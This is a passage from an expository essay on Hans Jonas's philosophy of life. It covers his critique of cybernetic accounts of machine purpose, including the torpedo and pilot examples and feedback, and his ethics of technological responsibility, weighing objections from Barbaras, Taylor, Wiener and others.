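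### Plants, animals and human beings

The levels of life in *The Phenomenon of Life* differ in how much distance an organism can put between itself and what it needs. Plants have very little, because their roots in the soil and leaves in the light keep them in constant contact with their supplies. They build their own organic substances from these supplies, so they hardly wait between needing something and getting it.

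Animals live on organic matter made by other organisms, which is usually some distance away. Jonas derived perception, movement and emotion from this fact. A fox has to perceive the hare at a distance and move to reach it. Because the chase takes time, the fox also needs desire to keep it running before it has caught anything. Fear works in the same way for a danger that has not yet arrived. Perception and movement thus bridge a gap in space, while emotion bridges a gap in time. None of the three would be of much use without the others, since a fox that saw the hare and felt nothing would have no reason to run.

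The gap also makes new kinds of suffering possible. An animal can be disappointed because it wants things it does not yet have, and afraid because it can see danger coming. Nor does the gap make animals more secure, since many plants outlive them. Jonas therefore argued that survival is a poor standard for judging life, because by that standard a stone would rank above any living thing. He concluded that perceiving and feeling are part of what an animal lives for, as well as means of staying alive.

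Jonas held that making images distinguishes human beings from other animals. Someone who looks at a drawing of a bison sees a bison and knows that none is there. Seeing a likeness means seeing that two things are the same in one respect and different in another, which requires a mind that can separate the look of a thing from the thing itself. Abstraction and symbols come from this separation, as does a kind of distance from what is in front of us that no other animal has.

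Hverven and Netland, who defend much of the argument, find this ladder unsatisfactory. Jonas suggested that man may be "the measure of all things", and that we understand other beings by subtracting from the human case until we reach bare matter. On this scheme an eagle has locomotion, as we do, and less of everything else. Yet flying gives the eagle an experience and a freedom that people know only vaguely, through aeroplanes and hang-gliders. Hverven and Netland also note, as Leon Kass and Vittorio Hösle did before them, that Jonas left out sexual reproduction, symbiosis and the bond between parents and offspring. This omission also weakens the basic argument. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is acting for a purpose, but that purpose can hardly be its own continued existence.

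### "Is God a Mathematician?"

The third essay in the book takes its title from a remark by the physicist James Jeans, who had suggested that the architect of the universe looks like a pure mathematician. Jonas took the remark literally and imagined a god who had created the world purely as Descartes's extended things and knew it only in that way. This god could follow every particle. In an organism he would see atoms arriving and leaving under the same laws as everywhere else, and he would need nothing more to predict what happened next. For him the individual organism would be reducible to these separate lines of cause and effect, as a wave is to the motions of the water.

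Jonas said the god would have calculated correctly but missed "the point of life itself", which is that an organism is an individual centred on itself. We know this because we have bodies; as Jonas put it, "life can be known only by life". We also know that seeing is an experience as well as a physical and chemical process. A god who did not know this would know less about the world than we do, so Jonas concluded that no such divine mathematician exists.

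The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a complete physics would tell us everything, provided we grant that our own experience is real. It is less successful as an account of organisms in general. The god's ignorance of sight shows that his picture of creatures that see is incomplete, but to show the same about his picture of a yeast cell, Jonas would have to know already that yeast has an inner side. The slogan is also ambiguous. It may mean that only a living being could have the concept of need or striving, which is plausible, or that being alive enables us to tell which other things strive, which is much harder to defend.

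### The charge of anthropomorphism

John Yolton raised this objection in a 1967 review, and the French philosopher Renaud Barbaras sharpened it in 2010. Barbaras argues that Jonas first identifies life by an external process, metabolism, and then attributes to it an inwardness he knows only from his own case. Since nothing in the external process justifies this step, Barbaras concludes that Jonas projects human experience onto cells. Worse, on this reading, Jonas keeps Descartes's split between outside and inside while claiming to overcome it. In 2016, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward argued that science has found no purposes in nonhuman nature, and that Jonas sides with anthropomorphism against science.

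Jonas's 1966 book already contains an answer to Villalobos and Ward. He called the exclusion of purposes from scientific explanation "an a priori prohibition of modern science". It is a rule that guides research, not a result of it, so scientists who follow it cannot claim to have found that purposes are absent. The reply is fair, but it only leaves open the possibility that purposes exist. Biologists have done very well under the prohibition, and a critic can reasonably ask what they lose by keeping it.

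Jonas answered that at least one case of purpose is beyond dispute. People who argue that purposes are unreal are trying to convince somebody, which is itself a purpose. If they call their own sense of purpose an illusion, then by their own account they are not trying to communicate anything. This argument shows that human beings have purposes, but not that anything else does.

Barbaras's objection is harder to meet, partly because Jonas himself wrote that the observer makes an "interpolation" from the outward evidence to an inner identity. Hverven and Netland reply that he did not think of this as a calculation from one's own case. In *Organism and Freedom* he described how people check whether something is alive by seeing whether an accident victim breathes, tickling a lizard with a stalk of grass, or watching a sapling for some days to see if it grows. Even before they know anything about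 metabolism, they expect living things to do something. In an essay of 1969 he denied that we learn about other minds by projecting our own. He argued that a child comes to know its own mind by dealing with other people, and that animals, too, recognise greed or aggression in the eyes, posture or smell of other species.

This makes crude projection an unlikely reading, at least for animals, but Jonas was not consistent. A few pages after the lizard, he writes that we observe only its movements and know about excitement from ourselves, as Hverven and Netland admit. Direct recognition is also unavailable for organisms such as bacteria, where the argument most needs it, because we cannot meet their gaze. Jonas's own account also implies that people are prone to see life where there is none, since he thought that early people took the whole world to be alive and found death the great mystery.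 If direct recognition misled them about rivers and winds, it needs a test, and Jonas offers metabolism. But metabolism is a sign of inwardness only if the argument in the earlier essays works, so recognition cannot support that argument.

### What natural selection explains

A Darwinian can explain why a bacterium swims towards sugar without supposing that it wants anything. The behaviour looks purposeful because bacteria that swam towards sugar left more descendants than those that did not. Jonas did not ask biologists for a different explanation. But as the philosopher Lawrence Vogel explains, Jonas thought that Darwinism, by removing purposes from life on earth, had completed the nihilism that began when the heavens lost their meaning. He also thought that the theory of evolution had done more than any philosophical critique to undo Descartes's dualism.

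Descartes could treat animals as mechanisms because he set the human mind apart from nature. Darwin placed humans and animals in one family. Jonas observed that if we descend from animals, then they are related to creatures who feel and strive, which makes it implausible that feeling and striving appeared from nowhere in a single species. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (1994), in *Une analyse critique du néo-finalisme dans la philosophie de H. Jonas*, describes this reasoning as a backward light, because Jonas explains the simplest forms of life by what later came of them, whereas a biologist would explain the later forms by the simpler ones.

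Jonas also criticised epiphenomenalism, one account of feeling open to a strict materialist, which holds that the brain produces mental states that have no effect on anything. He objected that this gives matter a mysterious power to produce something that has no effect. The view is especially difficult for a Darwinian, because natural selection can favour pain and hunger only if they affect what animals do. This is a good argument that feeling affects behaviour where it exists, but it does not show whether a bacterium has any.

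A defender of Jonas could rightly add that selection presupposes beings that maintain and reproduce themselves, and so cannot explain why such beings exist. But chemists who study the origin of life look for that explanation in chemistry, and they need not assume that the first cells cared about anything. Jonas can claim at most that selection leaves open whether organisms have inwardness, since it would favour the same behaviour with or without it.

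Hottois suspects that Jonas wanted to find purposes in nature because his ethics needed them. The dates count against the simplest version of this charge, since Jonas wrote the letters of 1944 more than thirty years before the ethics, and Hottois himself grants that the idea serves a purely theoretical interest in the 1966 book.

Jonas's appeal to continuity has a more damaging problem. Gradual change can produce something new, as when flying animals evolved from ancestors that could not fly at all. Jonas placed the beginning of inwardness at the beginning of life because any later point seemed arbitrary. But the passage from chemistry to the first cells was presumably gradual too, so by the same reasoning he should have extended inwardness to lifeless matter. He declined to say that matter feels, and criticised the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead for what he took to be this view. Instead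 he credited matter with a "genuine potency" for life. The phrase could mean only that matter was able to become alive, or it could mean that matter was already tending towards life, which is close to what he had told Lore in January 1944.

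## The case against purposeful machines, 1943–1966

While Jonas was working out his ideas about living things, scientists in the United States were claiming that some machines have purposes too. This claim became a founding idea of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Jonas had reason to take it seriously, because it might lead to a single account of nature covering both matter and mind, which he also wanted. But if a torpedo can have a purpose, then purpose does not require inwardness, and much of his account of the organism becomes unnecessary.

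### Purpose as the correction of error

The idea came out of anti-aircraft gunnery, the branch of the army in which Jonas was then serving. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. He and Bigelow then wrote a seven-page paper with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard.

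In January 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study objects by their inputs and outputs, leaving aside their inner organisation. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event.

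Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that their definition of purposeful behavior was vague and tried to clarify it with examples. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement is not purposeful, because it does not strive towards any specific final condition. People can fire a gun at a target or at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. But a torpedo that finds its own target is, in their words, "intrinsically purposeful".

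Such a torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that the system uses its deviation from a set state to reduce that deviation. The best-known early example is the governor that James Watt invented for steam engines in 1788. As *The Engineering of Purpose* explains, two metal balls spin on either side of an upright shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, gravity pulls the balls down and the valve opens. This keeps the speed roughly constant without an operator, even though the steam pressure and the load vary. The feedback is negative because the response opposes the change that caused it. Positive feedback adds to the change, as when a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker produces a howl.

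A correction can also be too strong. Suppose a steering device measures a ship's error at regular intervals and each time turns the ship back by K times that error, so an error e becomes e − Ke. If K is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If K is 1.5, the ship overshoots, but the error still shrinks, from 10 degrees on one side to 5 on the other and then 2.5 on the first. If K is 2.5, the swings grow from 10 degrees to 15 and then to 22.5, and the ship never settles on its course.

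Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light and fails in this way. They compared it with patients whose cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is diseased. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Jonas, like Wiener, called this condition purpose tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested in 1943 that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

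The comparison is a good reason to think that human movement depends on feedback, since overcorrection would produce the same failure in a hand as in a machine. But a patient who spills the water wants to drink as much as anyone else does, so his purpose must be distinct from the faulty feedback that controls his hand. A cybernetician could answer that the purpose lies in some larger loop that still works and makes him try again.

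Many scientists had rejected teleology because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. The new definition did avoid this problem, since a torpedo turns in response to signals that reach it now. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between purpose and determinism, the view that earlier events fix later ones. They acknowledged that machines and organisms differ deeply in material and structure, but wrote that neither had yet shown a unique characteristic that would require a different method of study.

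Some of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's own observations fit the definition poorly. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. They counted the strike as purposeful because signals from the goal had directed it beforehand, but then the snake's purpose during the strike cannot consist in correcting anything. They also drew the concept of purpose from the awareness of voluntary action, which no observer of inputs and outputs can see. When we pick up a glass, they wrote, we choose the goal and not which muscles to contract, and this is "a physiological fact" rather than an interpretation. Their method left this awareness out, and most of Jonas's objections concern what they lost by doing so.

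By the end of the decade cyberneticians were making larger claims. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, recalls that the Macy Conferences, where cybernetics took shape, originally had "teleological mechanisms" in their title. In 1948 Lawrence Frank introduced a volume of papers on such mechanisms, presenting the work as progress towards a better understanding of purposive behaviour without psychic forces or final causes. In *Cybernetics*, published the same year, Wiener dismissed as badly posed the long dispute between mechanists and vitalists, who believed that living things contain a special non-physical force.

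### Taylor's objections and the reply of 1950

Richard Taylor, a philosopher who taught at Brown University, objected before Jonas did. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he found fault with nearly every definition in the 1943 paper. He observed that under the paper's definition of behaviour, a motionless object behaves whenever other things move around it. He noted that the word "correlation" appears in the paper only once, undefined, and that in ordinary usage any two things that are mutually related are correlated. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly introducing human purposes.

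The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contained Richard Taylor's criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Rosenblueth and Wiener began their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, by saying that there seemed to be "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

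Rosenblueth and Wiener held that if purpose is to mean anything in science, people must be able to recognise it from the act, without speculating about the nature of the thing that acts. An observer can test, for example, whether a car is chasing a man. If it follows him whichever way he turns, it is chasing him, whoever or whatever is steering. On this view, if the word "purpose" applies to organisms, it also applies to machines that behave in the same way. As objects of scientific inquiry, they wrote, human beings do not differ from machines.

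This is a strong defence of their method. Zoologists cannot ask a dog what it wants, and if they may not infer its goal from what it does, they can hardly study its goals at all. But the phrase "as objects of scientific inquiry" limits the conclusion. An observer who records only tears will find no difference between a widow and an actress playing one, but that result comes from what the observer chose to record and is little evidence about grief. The reply justifies using one vocabulary for dogs and torpedoes in the study of behaviour, but the method cannot settle whether both have purposes in the same sense, because it excludes everything but behaviour.

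They also criticized Taylor for not saying what he thought purpose was. He accepted the criticism and explained purpose through desire and belief, so that a person acts purposefully if he wants something and believes that his action will help to bring it about. He added that in 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed almost the same thesis as theirs, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Jonas would have agreed that wanting is essential to purpose, but he could not have made belief a condition, because he ascribed purposes to single-celled organisms, which presumably believe nothing.

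### Final conditions, clocks and roulette wheels

Jonas presented his own paper on 14 January 1953 and published it that year in *Social Research* as *A Critique of Cybernetics*. Sachs misdates it to 1952. Jonas left specialists to judge cybernetics as a science but objected to the philosophy its spokesmen drew from it. Earlier materialists had explained bodies but not the mind, so dualism had survived. Cyberneticians now offered one mechanical model for both. If it worked, Jonas wrote, "for the first time since Aristotelianism we would have a unified doctrine" of reality.

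Jonas began with the phrase "final condition". Every process that stops has a final condition, in the sense of a last one. An organism ends in death, and by the second law of thermodynamics an isolated system ends in a state of maximum entropy, in which its energy has spread out evenly and nothing more can happen. If a goal is merely the condition in which a process ends, then the goal of every living thing is to die and the goal of everything is to run down. Since nobody means this by a goal, Jonas concluded that the definition leaves out what makes an end state something to aim at.

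The 1943 definition also requires that the behaviour be active and that the final condition involve a correlation with something else. These additions do not help much, because the definition, read literally, still makes the cooling of a cup of hot coffee purposeful. The coffee is active because it gives off its own heat, and it stops cooling when it reaches a definite relation to something else, the temperature of the room. The remaining gap even controls the process, since the coffee cools quickly while the difference is large and slowly when it is small.

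There is still a physical difference between the coffee and a heating system with a thermostat, and it does not depend on anybody's wishes. The coffee drifts to the temperature of its surroundings. The heating system uses a separate supply of energy to keep a room at 20 degrees on a freezing day, and it burns more fuel when someone opens a window. Jonas's objection therefore defeats the definition of purpose in terms of a final condition, but not the narrower definition in terms of feedback, on which the claim about the torpedo depends.

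Jonas also turned the examples of the clock and the roulette wheel against Rosenblueth and colleagues. A clock does have a final condition, because it stops when its spring runs down, and a roulette ball comes to rest in a numbered slot after every spin. They could deny that these are goals only because nobody buys a clock to see it stop and a casino wants the ball to favour no number. They claimed to describe the machines but were relying on the purposes of the people who use them.

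The cyberneticians could give up both examples without weakening their argument much. If someone moves the hands of a clock forward, the clock keeps running without correcting the error, whereas an engine with a governor recovers its speed after a sudden load. An observer can see this difference without knowing what anyone wants from either machine.

The user's purpose matters again, though, when the machine goes wrong. A homing torpedo with a misaligned sensor might always pass ten metres behind the ship. Its engineers would say that it misses. But an observer who knows only what the torpedo does would have to say that its goal is the patch of water ten metres behind the ship, and that it gets there every time. Calling this a miss requires knowing what the torpedo is for, which only the people who built or launched it can decide. Here the objection holds, and Taylor had already raised it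 in general terms. Even *The Things We Do*, a book sympathetic to feedback theories of behaviour, grants that something was still missing, including an account of where the purpose in such a system comes from. It also notes that the index to Wiener's *Cybernetics* lists "purpose" only under "purpose tremor".

### The torpedo and its pilot

Jonas then looked for the goal inside the torpedo. A homing torpedo has a receiver that responds to signals from the ship, a relay that passes on a current and a motor that moves the rudder. The receiver would respond the same way to a similar signal from any source, and the motor turns whenever current flows. Every part yields to the forces acting on it and, like all matter left to itself, runs down towards equilibrium. No part has the goal of hitting the ship, and Jonas did not think connecting the parts in a feedback loop could create one.

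This step is unsound as it stands. No nerve cell in a gunner's brain wants to sink a ship, and no molecule in a fox is hungry, so the same reasoning would show that gunners and foxes have no purposes. Wholes often have properties their parts lack, as water is liquid although no single water molecule is.

The point about running down does not save the argument, because the chemical reactions in a fox also obey the second law. The fox maintains its order by taking in food and giving off heat, and a machine can also maintain some order while its fuel lasts. Wiener made this comparison in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), writing that machines and organisms both seem to resist the general increase of entropy locally and for a time. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, considered energy irrelevant because what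 went round the circuit was information. On this view, Jonas was examining the wrong feature of the parts.

Jonas could have given a better reply from his own account of the organism. A rudder motor is the same motor on a shelf as in a torpedo, but the parts of a living body exist only because the whole body keeps renewing them. A fox and a torpedo therefore differ in how the whole is organised. The absence of the goal from any single part cannot distinguish them, because it is true of both.

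His next example was a torpedo with a human pilot, which suited a debate with cyberneticians because Wiener had named their field after the Greek word for a steersman. The pilot watches the target and moves the rudder, and the purpose is clearly his, not the torpedo's. Engineers then replace him with a device that picks up signals from the ship and moves the rudder as he did. This device is one more mechanical part, so by the previous step it has no purpose. In Jonas's view, the torpedo as a whole has no purpose either, because it had none while the pilot was aboard and cannot gain one by losing the only part that did.

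This argument assumes what it should prove, that the pilot's purpose is something over and above guiding the torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues denied this. If having a purpose consists in guiding behaviour towards a goal by correcting errors, then whatever takes over the guiding also takes over the purpose, and the purpose does not have to spread. The car example in the 1950 reply also assumes its conclusion, but in the other direction. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked only about the analysis of the car's behaviour, which already excluded anything a driver might have besides behaviour.

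The example helps Jonas more if two pilots steer the same course to the same ship, one because he wants to sink it and the other only to spare his family the disgrace of his refusing. They steer identically but have different purposes, so a purpose cannot be the same thing as the steering. A cybernetician would answer that the two men would act differently in other circumstances, for instance if they heard over the radio that the war had ended. This is probably true, but it means that we identify a human purpose by how a person would act across a wide range of situations, most of which have nothing to do with ships. A torpedo that can only approach a target has almost no such range of behavior, so even by the cyberneticians' own standard it has a purpose only in a very limited sense.

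Jonas next considered the officer who sends the torpedo out. This commander regards the pilot as part of the weapon, values him for steering accurately, and will readily replace him with a device that steers better. To the commander, the pilot and the device are alike because both serve his purpose. But the pilot also wants or fears things on his own account. Jonas accused the cyberneticians of mistaking the commander's point of view for a description of the pilot, and so confusing serving a purpose with having one.

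Jonas thought ordinary language encourages this confusion. When a machine takes over a human task, people describe the machine in words for human abilities, such as "seeking" or "remembering", and soon use the machine to explain those abilities. Someone who has called a torpedo "target-seeking" may go on to call a sailor looking for his friend in a crowd a target-seeking system, and wrongly think this reveals something new about the sailor.

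The distinction between serving a purpose and having one is the most durable part of the essay. It stands even if the pilot argument fails, and it explains why a homing torpedo looks purposeful to people who would never think it alive. But it does not rule out that a thing made to serve someone's purpose also has purposes of its own. The pilot serves others' purposes and has his own, and so does a sheepdog, which shepherds have bred and trained for their ends but which still wants food. The distinction means we cannot infer that a machine has purposes merely because it serves ours, but Jonas needed a further argument to show that it has none.

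### The theorist's own purposes

Before making that argument, Jonas asked how cyberneticians would explain themselves. They describe the behaviour of animals and other people in terms of signals and feedback. But a cybernetician who writes a paper is trying to find the truth and convince his readers. If a friend asked why he had taken up the subject, he would give reasons rather than describe the circuits in his nervous system. According to Jonas, he therefore has a theory of everyone's purposes but his own, and he grants himself a standpoint that he denies to the people he studies.

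The argument resembles the one Jonas used against people who call purposes unreal. But the cyberneticians said that purposes are real and offered an analysis of them, which they could apply to themselves without contradiction. A scientist compares predictions with observations and changes the theory when they differ, which is closer to error correction than most human activities are.

The remaining objection is narrower. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, but the result does not matter to it, whereas a scientist minds being wrong. The question is whether a feedback account can include this concern or has to take it for granted. Rosenblueth and Wiener avoided the question when they wrote about human beings as objects of inquiry, which left out the person who conducts the inquiry and wants it to succeed.

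### Machines without needs

Jonas ended by arguing that the machines lacked emotion. The cyberneticians modeled an animal as organs that receive signals and organs that act on them. Jonas denied that these could give an animal a goal without emotion, which he had joined to them in his account of animal life. A fox that has just eaten may see a hare and stay where it is. Its eyes supply the same information as when it was hungry, but the hare is no longer a goal.

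Jonas made the same complaint about the cyberneticians' picture of society as a network in which people exchange information, saying that they did not explain what the information was about or why anyone should want it. Sachs takes this to be the crux of the critique. On his reading, Jonas thought feedback was at most necessary for biological purpose, not sufficient, because the concept of feedback does not include need or interest.

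The engineers could answer the case of the fox, because a system can respond to its own internal state as well as to outside signals. At the end of the 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol, which he called tortoises. A tortoise turned away from bright light when its battery was charged, and drove towards the light in its hutch to recharge when the battery was low. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) the psychiatrist Ross Ashby described an animal as a system that must keep certain variables, such as its temperature, within limits to survive. He had already built a machine, the homeostat, that changed its own settings until its variables became stable.

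Jonas needed his claim about existence to argue against these machines. A machine exists whether or not it is running. An engine can stand idle for a year and still be the same engine when somebody lights the boiler. If one of Walter's tortoises failed to reach its hutch, it stopped and Walter could recharge its battery, but a fox that fails to find food dies and nobody can restart it. The fox's activity keeps it in existence, which is why Jonas thought only living things have needs and act on them.

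This is a real difference between foxes and the machines of 1953, but it does not hold for all organisms at all times. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss and water, can dry out until their metabolism practically stops, then revive when wet. While dry, they resemble the idle engine. Jonas could say that a dried tardigrade has no needs until it revives, or that its needs persist while nothing in it is active. The second answer would separate need from the activity in which he had located it. The first is more consistent, but it implies that an organism can exist for years without any concern for its own existence.

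The claim about needs also depends on the disputed step in Jonas's account of metabolism, from being active to having something at stake. He sketched the reasons for that step only briefly in 1953. When he reprinted the essay in *The Phenomenon of Life* as "Cybernetics and Purpose: A Critique", he put it fifth, after the essays on metabolism and on how perception, movement and emotion belong together in animals. Readers of the book therefore know his theory of need before they reach the torpedo example. Readers of the 1953 version in *Social Research* had mainly the examples of the torpedo and its pilot, which cannot by themselves establish that a machine has no purposes.

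By the time of the reprint, much of the scientific case for cybernetics had been accepted. In his preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener could treat the role of feedback in engineering and biology as well established. Jonas did not dispute this, since he had never denied that animals use feedback. The philosophical claim that machines can have purposes also survived his criticism. William Powers, who later developed a theory of behaviour as feedback control, maintained in *The Control of Perception* that a mechanism can have inner purposes "in the full humanistic sense".

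## How technology became an ethical question for Jonas, 1959–1976

Jonas had argued with the cyberneticians about what machines are. From the late 1950s he became more interested in how machines and the science behind them affect the people who have them. He wrote about this in essays for particular occasions, and did not claim until 1972 that modern technology requires a new ethics.

### Knowledge that is already power

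Jonas first gave "The Practical Uses of Theory" (1959) as a lecture in New York in 1958. In it, as Fossa (2019) explains in *Tradition and critical thinking*, he contrasted two ideals of knowledge. For the Greek philosophers, the highest knowledge was the contemplation of eternal things. People sought it for its own sake, but it also guided them, because someone who had understood the good would know how to use his other knowledge. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman of the early seventeenth century, wanted knowledge to relieve human need and judged it by its results.

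Jonas argued that power over nature is built into modern science, not added later by engineers. A physicist breaks a process down into measurable factors and makes them act under conditions he has set. Someone who has learned this way that a longer pendulum swings more slowly also knows how to slow down a pendulum clock. Even astronomy can give such power, although nobody can rearrange a star. The theory of how stars burn, which physicists worked out in the 1930s, describes the same kind of reaction that they released in the hydrogen bomb in 1952.

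Scientific knowledge enables a scientist to judge whether a use is effective, but not whether it is worthy. Bacon saw this problem and relied on Christian charity to direct the new power. Jonas concluded that benevolence "must be called in from the outside". He also doubted that power over things makes people free, since they come to depend on each new thing they use.

The Greeks knew that useful knowledge can serve bad ends. Aristotle observed that a doctor's skill enables him to cause disease as well as cure it. But according to Jonas, the Greeks ranked such skills below knowledge of ends, whereas science, the most respected knowledge in the modern world, does not deal with ends. People may still have knowledge of ends, but they have to get it from somewhere other than science.

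### What progress may ask of a patient

In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher exposed a series of unethical experiments on patients. According to Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, he wanted to protect legitimate research rather than restrict it, but he set off a much wider debate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then invited Jonas to comment "philosophically" on the subject, which was new to him. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), he admitted that his initial feeling of moral rectitude had vanished once he read the researchers' own writings. He considered psychological experiments the most dubious and future biological ones the most dangerous, but he discussed medical experiments because the case for them was strongest.

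That case usually sets the good of society against the interests of a few individuals. Jonas replied that a society may demand sacrifices when its existence is at stake, as in a war or a great epidemic, but that deaths from cancer at the usual rate do not threaten its existence. He therefore called medical progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", a phrase that *Who's Winning the IRB Wars?* (2018) still quoted almost fifty years later. He concluded that a person who declines to take part in an experiment does nothing wrong. Fethe, in *Beyond voluntary consent*, defends this conclusion against later critics.

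Anyone who takes a tested drug has benefited from the people who first tried it. That is a good reason for gratitude, and perhaps for volunteering. But if those people helped freely, it is hard to see how their help gave society the right to require a similar service from those who benefited.

Jonas did not think that consent alone justified experimenting on a person. A soldier under orders still acts, but the subject of an experiment is a passive thing on which others act, for a purpose that may mean nothing to him. The subject can remedy this only by making the purpose his own. Jonas therefore wanted researchers to recruit themselves first, then other people who understood the project and cared about it, and only last the poor, the captive and the very sick. This put the easiest subjects to recruit, those in prisons and charity wards, at the end of the list. Fethe rejects the priority for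 committed volunteers. One difficulty with it is that those who care most about a study are often patients with the disease, whose hopes may distort their judgement.

In the same essay, Jonas wrote that our descendants have a right to an unplundered planet but no right to new miracle cures. He thought we wrong them if we ruin what they would have inherited, but not if arthritis is still incurable when they are born.

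### Four assumptions of earlier ethics

Jonas developed this thought in *Technology and Responsibility*, an address he gave to a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles in September 1972 and published in *Social Research* the following spring. He opened with a chorus from Sophocles' play *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. Man crosses the winter sea, nets the fish and ploughs the earth year after year, but the earth is "deathless" and does not tire. People build cities within this unchanging nature, and they need morality only there, in their dealings with one another. Jonas thought that all earlier ethics took this picture for granted. He found four assumptions in it and argued that modern technology had undermined them all.

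Earlier moralists assumed that what people do to nonhuman things is morally neutral, except in medicine. They thought a fisherman might be skilful or clumsy but could not harm the sea. Ecologists have since discovered from damage already done that people can harm the whole biosphere. Jonas reasoned that we are responsible for whatever is in our power, which now includes the biosphere.

They also assumed that only human beings matter morally. Jonas was more cautious in challenging this assumption, because concern for nature may simply be concern for the people who will need it. He nevertheless asked whether living nature might have a claim on us in its own right. His philosophy of the organism, which held that every living thing has ends of its own, gave him grounds for saying yes. But in 1972 he said only that we should stay open to the thought that science "may not tell the whole story about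 Nature".

The third assumption was that human nature stays the same. Jonas discussed three ways technology might alter it: postponing death, controlling behaviour and redesigning human genes. If people lived much longer, fewer children could be born, and the world would lose those who see it for the first time. He borrowed Arendt's word "natality" for this constant arrival of new people. He also warned that doctors who use drugs or electrodes to relieve a patient's distress might easily go on to relieve society of difficult people. He imagined schools giving children drugs to make them want to learn. Even if the drugs were harmless and the parents consented, the school would be treating the child as a mechanism instead of giving the child reasons.

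Finally, moralists assumed that the good or harm in an action lies close to it. They told people how to treat neighbours, friends and enemies, all of them contemporaries. But the effects of technology spread over the earth, last for generations and add up, so that each generation acts in circumstances its predecessors did not foresee. Usually many people cause the harm together, as when a million drivers change the air of a city. Jonas concluded that morality has to enter the sphere of production "in the form of public policy".

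He also borrowed the cyberneticians' concept of positive feedback to describe technical progress. Success gives people more power, managing that power requires further inventions, and each success makes them prouder of their technical side and more inclined to neglect their other sides.

### Power and foresight

Kant had held that an ordinary person needs no science to know what duty requires, and Jonas agreed that this was true when the effects of an action were close at hand. But when the effects reach around the world and into the distant future, he argued, people have a duty to know what they will be. He thought we cannot completely fulfil this duty, since we know more about how to make things than about how to predict their effects. Experience is little help, because the cumulative effects of technology keep producing situations that nobody has met before.

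Chlorofluorocarbons fit this description well. Engineers introduced these gases as refrigerants around 1930 because they were not flammable or toxic. In 1974, two years after the address, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Prediction lagged some forty years behind production but did catch up, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases. The gap that Jonas described is real, but its size varies. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* presents his later book as claiming that our power to anticipate results tends to shrink as our power to act grows. That claim is stronger than the one he made in 1972, and the ozone case is evidence against it.

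Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint. This conclusion needs a further premise, because we also don't know what harm restraint might cause. A society that forgoes an invention may lose the remedy for a later disaster. In his 1979 book, Jonas supplied a rule for such cases, which gives bad forecasts more weight than good ones.

### The new imperative and Kant's

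Jonas worded the new rule in four ways. In the best known, he asks us to act so that the effects of our actions "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The negative version requires that the effects "are not destructive of the future possibility of such life". He also put it more simply: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." The most general version asks us, in our present choices, to "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of" our will.

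These versions are not quite equivalent. If a government kept its people healthy and content by stimulating their brains, humanity might continue indefinitely, so the simple version would permit this. The best-known version would not, because it requires human life to be "genuine". Jonas wanted to protect a certain kind of human life as well as the survival of the species, but in 1972 he did not say precisely what makes a life genuine.

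Jonas compared his rule with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells a person to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that he could will to be a universal law. For example, someone might borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would no longer work, so his maxim contradicts itself when made universal. Jonas read this as a test of logic in which the actual consequences play no part.

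Jonas then applied Kant's test to a generation that lives well by ruining the earth for its successors. Its maxim passes because we can imagine the end of humanity without contradiction. Jonas argued that Kant's test therefore allows the sacrifice of the future, and that a different rule has to forbid it. He instead judged an action by whether its effects will leave human beings who can act. Kant's test also relies on a hypothetical universal practice, whereas industrial societies actually affect everyone.

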